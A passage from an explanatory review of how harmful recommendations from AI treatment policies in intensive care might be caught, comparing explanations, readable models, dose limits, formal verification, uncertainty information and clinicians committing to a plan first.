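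The tendency to follow wrong advice also appeared when there was no explanation, so it does not depend on the form of the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found in 51 studies that methods highlighting important inputs, as feature importance does, more often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, while their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations that used examples or medical concepts were linked to improvements in both opinions and decisions.

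### How treatment differs from diagnosis

**Treatment decisions often have no agreed answer.** A doctor who doubts a diagnosis of pneumonia can look at the X-ray again, but nothing in the record settles whether a dose of 0.2 micrograms per kg per minute is right. Doctors without a firm view of the right dose may be easier to sway, as the students were when they had first chosen the wrong drug. Or they may give the policy's opinion no special weight, like the intensive care clinicians who ignored the AI Clinician. Experiments on diagnosis cannot show which reaction is more common.

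Doses are continuous, so the nearest equivalent in diagnosis is an estimate on a scale. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first without help, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the scan with earlier images. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the last improvement was not significant.

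Individual clinicians reacted very differently. After the explanations appeared, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate, and nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit.

Such differences matter more for doses. Suppose an explanation moves nine doctors 0.02 closer to the right vasopressor dose and a tenth doctor 0.10 further above it. The average error falls by 0.008, but one patient gets an overdose. Errors of equal size may also do unequal harm. An estimate 20 days too high is as inaccurate as one 20 days too low, but too much vasopressor injures patients differently from too little.

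**Treatment outcomes arrive late and are hard to interpret.** A biopsy or later scan can show that a diagnosis was wrong, but a patient's outcome rarely shows whether a different dose would have been better. Doctors therefore get less feedback on which treatment advice to distrust.

**The decision is repeated.** The diagnosis experiments asked for one judgement per patient, but a policy that works in four-hour steps makes 18 recommendations in three days. Suppose it gives the same patient harmful advice six times, and the doctor accepts harmful advice 17% of the time, as in the simulated intensive care unit. If the decisions were independent, the chance of accepting it at least once would be:

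1 − 0.83⁶ = 67%

Real decisions depend on one another. A doctor who rejected a harmful dose at eight o'clock will probably reject it again at noon, which lowers the risk. A doctor who accepted it also has a chance to correct the mistake at the next step. After a shift change, the new doctor brings a fresh view but has to catch the error again.

Accepting a dose also changes the advice that follows. Accepting a diagnosis doesn't change the X-ray, but giving a litre of fluid changes the patient's measurements and is recorded as an earlier dose. For the sepsis policy that Gross studied, earlier fluid was usually the most important feature. If a doctor accepted a harmful dose from such a policy, the next feature-importance chart could faithfully show that dose as the main reason for the next recommendation.

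## Other ways to catch a harmful recommendation

Designers have proposed several other safeguards, and most of them don't depend on a clinician reading a feature-importance chart at the bedside.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it does not need | Harmful advice it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy simple enough to read | Before use and at the bedside | A separate explanation that might be unfaithful | Advice from a false rule that looks sensible |
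| Expert review of a few situations | Before use | Reading at the bedside | Errors that the available data do not reveal |
| Dose limits | At each recommendation | Any explanation or reader | Harmful doses within the limits |
| Formal verification | Before use | Reading at the bedside | Errors in the model of how patients respond |
| Withholding advice when data are thin | At each recommendation | Any explanation or reader | Errors supported by plenty of misleading data |
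| Information about reliability | At the bedside | The reasons for the recommendation | Bad advice that appears reliable |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | At the bedside | Any explanation | Errors the clinician would also have made |

### Policies simple enough to read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for models that people can read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which ones.

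A readable policy needs no separate explanation that might be unfaithful to it. Readers can also see what the policy leaves out. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. A doctor who could read all of a treatment policy's rules would similarly see that none of them mentions a tumour.

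Simple policies also leave less room for data errors. COMPAS has more than 130 inputs, so if 1% contain typing errors, most defendants' forms will have at least one. At the same error rate, 38% of patients would have at least one error in the data for a policy that uses 48 features, compared with 3% for a policy that uses three.

Rudin argues that simpler models can be as accurate as complex ones when the data have meaningful features, as most patient records would, though many developers believe otherwise. On data from a Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS. Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing to build, and that companies find it harder to profit from them.

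Researchers can check predictions of arrest against what happened, but records do not contain the right dose for each patient. This makes it hard to show that a simple treatment policy is as good as a complex one, or that a complex policy is more accurate.

A more serious objection is that people may catch fewer mistakes when they can see how a model works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the model's formula. People who saw a formula with two features were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But for apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, where the model's price was much too high, people who saw a formula corrected the price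 less than people who didn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartments. When they added a note pointing out the unusual layout, the difference essentially disappeared. Doctors know far more about patients than these participants knew about apartments, so the effect may be weaker in a hospital. The participants understood the simple model well, but they did not catch more of its errors.

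### The asthma rule

The best-known success of a readable model came from inspecting it before use. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of dying, so that hospitals could treat them as outpatients. One of their models was a set of readable rules, and one rule assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma.

The pattern in the records was real. As *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains, patients with asthma got prompt care and aggressive treatment, which lowered their risk below that of other patients. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent them home without that treatment.

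The neural networks in the project were more accurate, but the researchers considered them too risky to use on patients. Caruana (2017), one of the researchers, thinks the networks had probably learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody knew about. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) lists further patterns that a readable model revealed, in which chest pain, heart disease and obstructed airways also seemed to lower the risk. The readable model would suit a health insurer, which needs to know what happens under ordinary care, but it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

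The people who found the asthma rule could examine it apart from any one patient and change the model. A doctor at the bedside would have seen one patient with a low risk score. The rule was also easy to notice because it contradicted medical knowledge. A rule that gave less fluid to patients with failing kidneys might have passed the same inspection, even if it came from misleading records.

### Sepsis policies as small decision trees

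Some algorithms that Rudin recommends build a readable model by minimising:

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

If λ is 0.01 and size is the number of rules, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Treatment records don't show which treatment was right, so the algorithm can't count errors. Distillation avoids this problem by training a simple model to reproduce a complex policy's recommendations. The simple model is a surrogate, but a hospital can use it in place of the original policy.

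In the 2025 paper *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles trained neural networks on the Boston intensive care database and distilled them into small decision trees. Training a network partly to imitate doctors raised its agreement with them from 0.231 to 0.906, where 1 is complete agreement, without lowering its estimated value. The trees' agreement with the networks was at least 0.998.

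Neither figure measures whether the advice is sound. A policy that usually agrees with doctors will surprise them less often with a dangerous dose, but it will also repeat their mistakes and add less to their own judgment.

The fidelity figure reduces the earlier worry that surrogates miss unusual recommendations. If both figures are shares of the same policy's recommendations, the network differs from doctors 9.4% of the time and the tree differs from the network at most 0.2% of the time. The tree would then reproduce about 98% of the unusual recommendations even if all the mismatches fell among them. If the hospital used the tree itself to make recommendations, fidelity would no longer matter, because the tree would be the policy.

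### Expert review of disputed decisions

Experts can review a policy more easily if it makes recommendations only where doctors disagree. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 102,844 hourly records of patients with low blood pressure and found 19 groups of similar patients whom doctors had treated differently. Their policy, which fits on one chart, recommends no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor or both for each group, using only options that doctors commonly chose.

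Zhang and colleagues reviewed the chart with clinicians' input and found some questionable advice. Two of the policy's three versions recommended no treatment for the two groups with the lowest blood pressure. The researchers suggest that treatment appeared to make little difference because many of these patients were beyond help. The advice resembles the minimal treatment that Gottesman and colleagues' policies recommended for the sickest patients, but Zhang and colleagues found it before any doctor had to decide whether to follow it.

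This kind of review examines the recommended treatment itself, so it doesn't depend on an explanation looking suspicious. It can identify doubtful advice but may not settle whether the advice is wrong. The researchers read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had chosen a different treatment from the one the policy recommended, and found general plans but no reasons for specific treatments. The policy also does not recommend doses, so the review could not reveal an overdose.

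### Hazard analysis and dose limits

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) first used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards for the AI Clinician, then counted how often doctors' recorded decisions met each definition.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous treatment | Share of doctors' decisions |
|---|---|---|
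| Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 54% |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 37% |

Researchers retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision in the records. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original policy recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, only 6% fewer. A penalty lowers the value the algorithm assigns to a hazardous dose but does not rule that dose out.

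Software could instead use the four definitions as hard limits and withhold any dose that breaks one. This would block all 18,929 recommendations without anyone having to read anything. It might also have stopped some of the extreme doses that doctors accepted in the simulated intensive care unit.

Such limits would miss less extreme errors. The doses recommended for the woman recovering from bypass surgery (212 mL of fluid per hour and a vasopressor at 0.13) are within all of them. Stricter limits would catch more harmful doses but also block more sound ones. Even the existing limits would sometimes block good treatment, because some patients with brain injuries need high blood pressure. Doctors may also have left low blood pressure untreated on purpose in patients who were dying.

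Limits could also lead doctors to check the remaining advice less carefully. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* warns that showing the AI component to be safe does not fully address how clinicians interact with it. A doctor who knows that software blocks dangerous doses may assume that any dose on the screen is safe.

### Formal verification

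A dose limit checks one recommendation at a time, whereas formal verification calculates the probability of different outcomes when a policy is followed for a whole hospital stay. Gross used a sepsis model with 717 states, built from about 17,000 patient records. For each state and treatment, the model gives the probability of every possible next state. If a policy assigns one treatment to each state, software can calculate the exact probability of survival or any other event in the model.

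In this model, the best possible policy gives a survival rate of 87.5% and the worst gives 63.3%. Gross's trained policy reached the maximum. At some point, it gave 54% of patients the highest dose of fluid without a vasopressor. A hospital could use the same method to calculate how often a policy withholds vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure, and reject the policy if it does so too often.

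The results are exact for the model but may be wrong for patients. In the earlier kidney example, a model built from the combined records would wrongly predict better survival with little fluid, and verification would then confirm the harmful policy as the best one.

### Withholding advice where data are thin

When a recommendation is based on very few patients, software can withhold it or warn the doctor. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) describe a method that identifies treatments rarely seen in the training data, estimates its confidence and offers several options. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) also combines recommendations with estimates of uncertainty. A hospital could set a minimum number of patients and hide any recommendation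 based on fewer.

Zhang and colleagues let their policy consider a treatment only if at least 20 similar patients had received it. The recommendation for the woman recovering from surgery was based on six patients, so this rule would have blocked it. But the rule would also block much of the AI Clinician's other advice, which is often based on equally few patients.

When software withholds advice, the doctor can continue with ordinary care, so the patient loses only the benefit the advice might have brought. The screen should show the reason, because a doctor might otherwise assume that no recommendation means no treatment is needed.

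Small samples are only one source of harmful advice. The kidney example had 100 patients on each treatment, which would easily meet a minimum of 20, but the recommendation was still wrong.

### Information about reliability

A system could also show clinicians how reliable a recommendation is instead of explaining the reasons for it. *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* (Cabitza and Parimbelli, 2026) proposes showing calibrated confidence scores, warnings that a patient is unlike those in the training data, and relevant past cases. A score is calibrated if advice given with 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time.

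For this proposal to work, the information must look worse when the advice is harmful, which is a version of the second premise. Clinicians must also read the information and act on it correctly. The proposal doesn't require a faithful account of the policy's reasoning.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested some of this information on 272 American adults recruited online. The participants, who were not clinicians, judged from personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. An AI system that was right in 32 of the 40 cases assisted everyone except a control group.

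| Information shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| AI's answer and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Knowing that the system was right 80% of the time did not help people decide which answers to reject. Knowing the system's accuracy for similar people helped, but no more than an ordinary confidence score did.

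*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) presents these results to physicians and describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the original results do not support this. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the eight wrong answers so that the reliability information was low for half and misleadingly high for the rest. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those who also saw its accuracy for similar people had 45% lower odds of following a wrong answer when that accuracy was low, but 88% higher odds when it was high. Confidence scores also reduced the odds when they were low and increased them when they were high.

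Across all eight wrong answers, neither kind of information significantly reduced how often people followed the AI. Their scores rose mainly because they followed more of its right answers. A well-calibrated system would assign high confidence to wrong answers less often, so it might protect people better than this experiment suggests.

Other experiments outside medicine are moderately encouraging:

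- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving puzzles recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw its predicted probabilities, and from 16.2% when they saw explanations by a language model. They also followed fewer right answers with probabilities (75.8% against 84.2%), and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.
- *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) reports a small gain in accuracy from showing uncertainty as well as the AI's prediction.
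- Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people how well an AI system performed on particular kinds of cases. In studies with 225 participants, this could make people and AI more accurate together.

Reliability is harder to measure for treatment. Software can count how often an income prediction was right for similar people, but it cannot do the same for a dose. It can still show how much evidence there is. For the woman recovering from surgery, the screen could have shown that all 6 similar patients survived on the recommended treatment, and that 148 of 161 survived on the most common one. Most doctors would see that six patients are too few to justify the change.

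Doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment saw a patient's closest matches. Software could also list the features on which the patient differs most from others in the same state. A lactate far above the state's average would give a doctor a specific reason to doubt the recommendation.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A hospital can ask doctors to enter a treatment plan before the software shows its recommendation. If the two differ greatly, the doctor can see that one of them may be wrong, regardless of how the software produced its recommendation.

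Some evidence suggests that people handle a model's mistakes better when they make their own judgment first. In one experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each apartment's price before seeing the model. Those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than people in two earlier experiments, who had seen the model first. The researchers think that people who looked at the apartment first were more likely to notice its odd layout. But this compares separate experiments, so other differences could explain the result. In the recent dermatology study, wrong advice also did more damage when people saw it before making their own diagnosis.

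Doctors who decide before seeing the recommendation can still accept harmful advice. In the simulated intensive care unit, all the doctors chose a dose first, and they accepted 17% of the harmful recommendations. A doctor may also enter a careless plan just to reach the next screen, or make the same mistake as the policy and so see no difference. Doctors who have committed to a plan may also be slower to accept sound advice that contradicts it.

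The extra time depends on how much of the decision doctors make twice. Doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment took about 80 seconds per patient. If reviewing the advice after making a plan took another 80 seconds, a doctor with 12 patients would spend 16 extra minutes in every four-hour step. The extra time could be much shorter, because the review might take only a few seconds when the recommendation matches the plan. Software could prompt a second look only when the recommended dose differs from the planned dose by more than a set amount.

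### Importance charts for developers and auditors

Feature importance is more useful to people who inspect a policy before it reaches patients. The policy that Gross trained had the highest survival rate possible in the model, so testing its performance would not have revealed a problem. Feature importance showed that it relied mainly on the previous dose of fluid. Such a policy could fail in a hospital where doctors dose differently, and a developer who knows this can retrain it.

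Festor and colleagues used Shapley values to study the doctors' hazardous decisions. Patients whose low blood pressure was left untreated tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate. Some of those decisions may therefore have been deliberate, which matters to anyone turning the hazard definitions into hard limits.

Even Rudin accepts that explanations can expose some faults. One neural network for reading X-rays had learned to respond to the word "portable", which appeared on images from mobile machines. Rudin writes that either a readable model or one with added explanations would have revealed this.

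Developers and auditors can compare charts for thousands of patients and have time to learn which reference the software used. If a feature in a chart looks suspicious, they can change its value, rerun the policy and see whether the dose changes. They can also remove a feature or stop the project, whereas a doctor can only decide what to do for one patient.

A feature-importance chart for the kidney policy would show auditors the same sensible reason that it shows a doctor, so they could not find the error from the chart alone. They would have to compare patients of equal severity, which would require the bedside observations that the doctors never recorded.
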